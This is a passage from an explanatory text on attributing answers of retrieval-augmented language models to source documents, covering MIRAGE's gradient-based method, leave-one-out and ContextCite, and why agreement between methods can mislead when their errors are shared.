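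This is good evidence about what triggers a citation, but weaker evidence that the citations are unfaithful. The study didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so it can't show that answering and citing use separate processes. The relevant document also contained both the name and the useful fact, while the unrelated one contained neither. Testing a document that named Uganda but didn't mention its capital would help show whether the model was responding to the name or the fact. The experiments covered one fairly small model, and others may cite differently.

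### Attribution from gradients, and what agreement shows

Reading a model's internals can also produce attributions directly. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) do this with MIRAGE, presented in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It works in two stages:

1. For each token of the answer, compare the model's predictions with and without the context. Keep the tokens whose predictions change substantially.
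2. For each of these tokens, use gradients to find the parts of the context that favoured it over what the model would have written without the context. Credit the documents that contain them.

The second stage uses a gradient, which measures how quickly the output would change if the input changed slightly, so it doesn't remove documents one at a time. In the bridge example, the probability of "14" falls sharply without the context, so the first stage keeps that token. The second stage can then credit the notice, the news item or both, whereas leave-one-out gives both scores near zero.

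Qi and colleagues found that MIRAGE's attributions agreed closely with human attributions on questions in several languages. On open-ended questions, its citations were comparable in quality to those the model wrote itself. Like SelfCite's benchmark, these tests mainly show whether the chosen documents support the answers.

MIRAGE isn't fully independent of perturbation either, because its first stage removes the whole context. If the model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1931, removing the context barely changes its prediction, and MIRAGE may attribute the answer to no document. Leave-one-out would also give the history a score near zero. The two methods could therefore agree even if the model had used the history.

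Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that an attribution is right if the methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two methods each choose the right passage out of ten 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine passages, they will choose the same wrong passage about 0.4% of the time, so they will be right in more than 99% of the cases where they agree. If they always make the same errors, they will agree every time and still be wrong in 20% of cases.

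How often two methods are wrong together is usually unknown, but their designs give some indication. ContextCite and leave-one-out both delete text, so they share all the side effects of deletion. MIRAGE shares some of them and adds its own, since a gradient can be small even when removing the whole passage would change the answer. A model that writes its own citations may choose sources by matching names, as Llama did, so its citations can be wrong when the other methods are right.

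A second method is most useful where the first is known to fail. For the bridge's opening date, editing the year in the history passage would reveal more than another removal-based method, because the edit can show that the model uses the passage even when leave-one-out and MIRAGE give it almost no credit.
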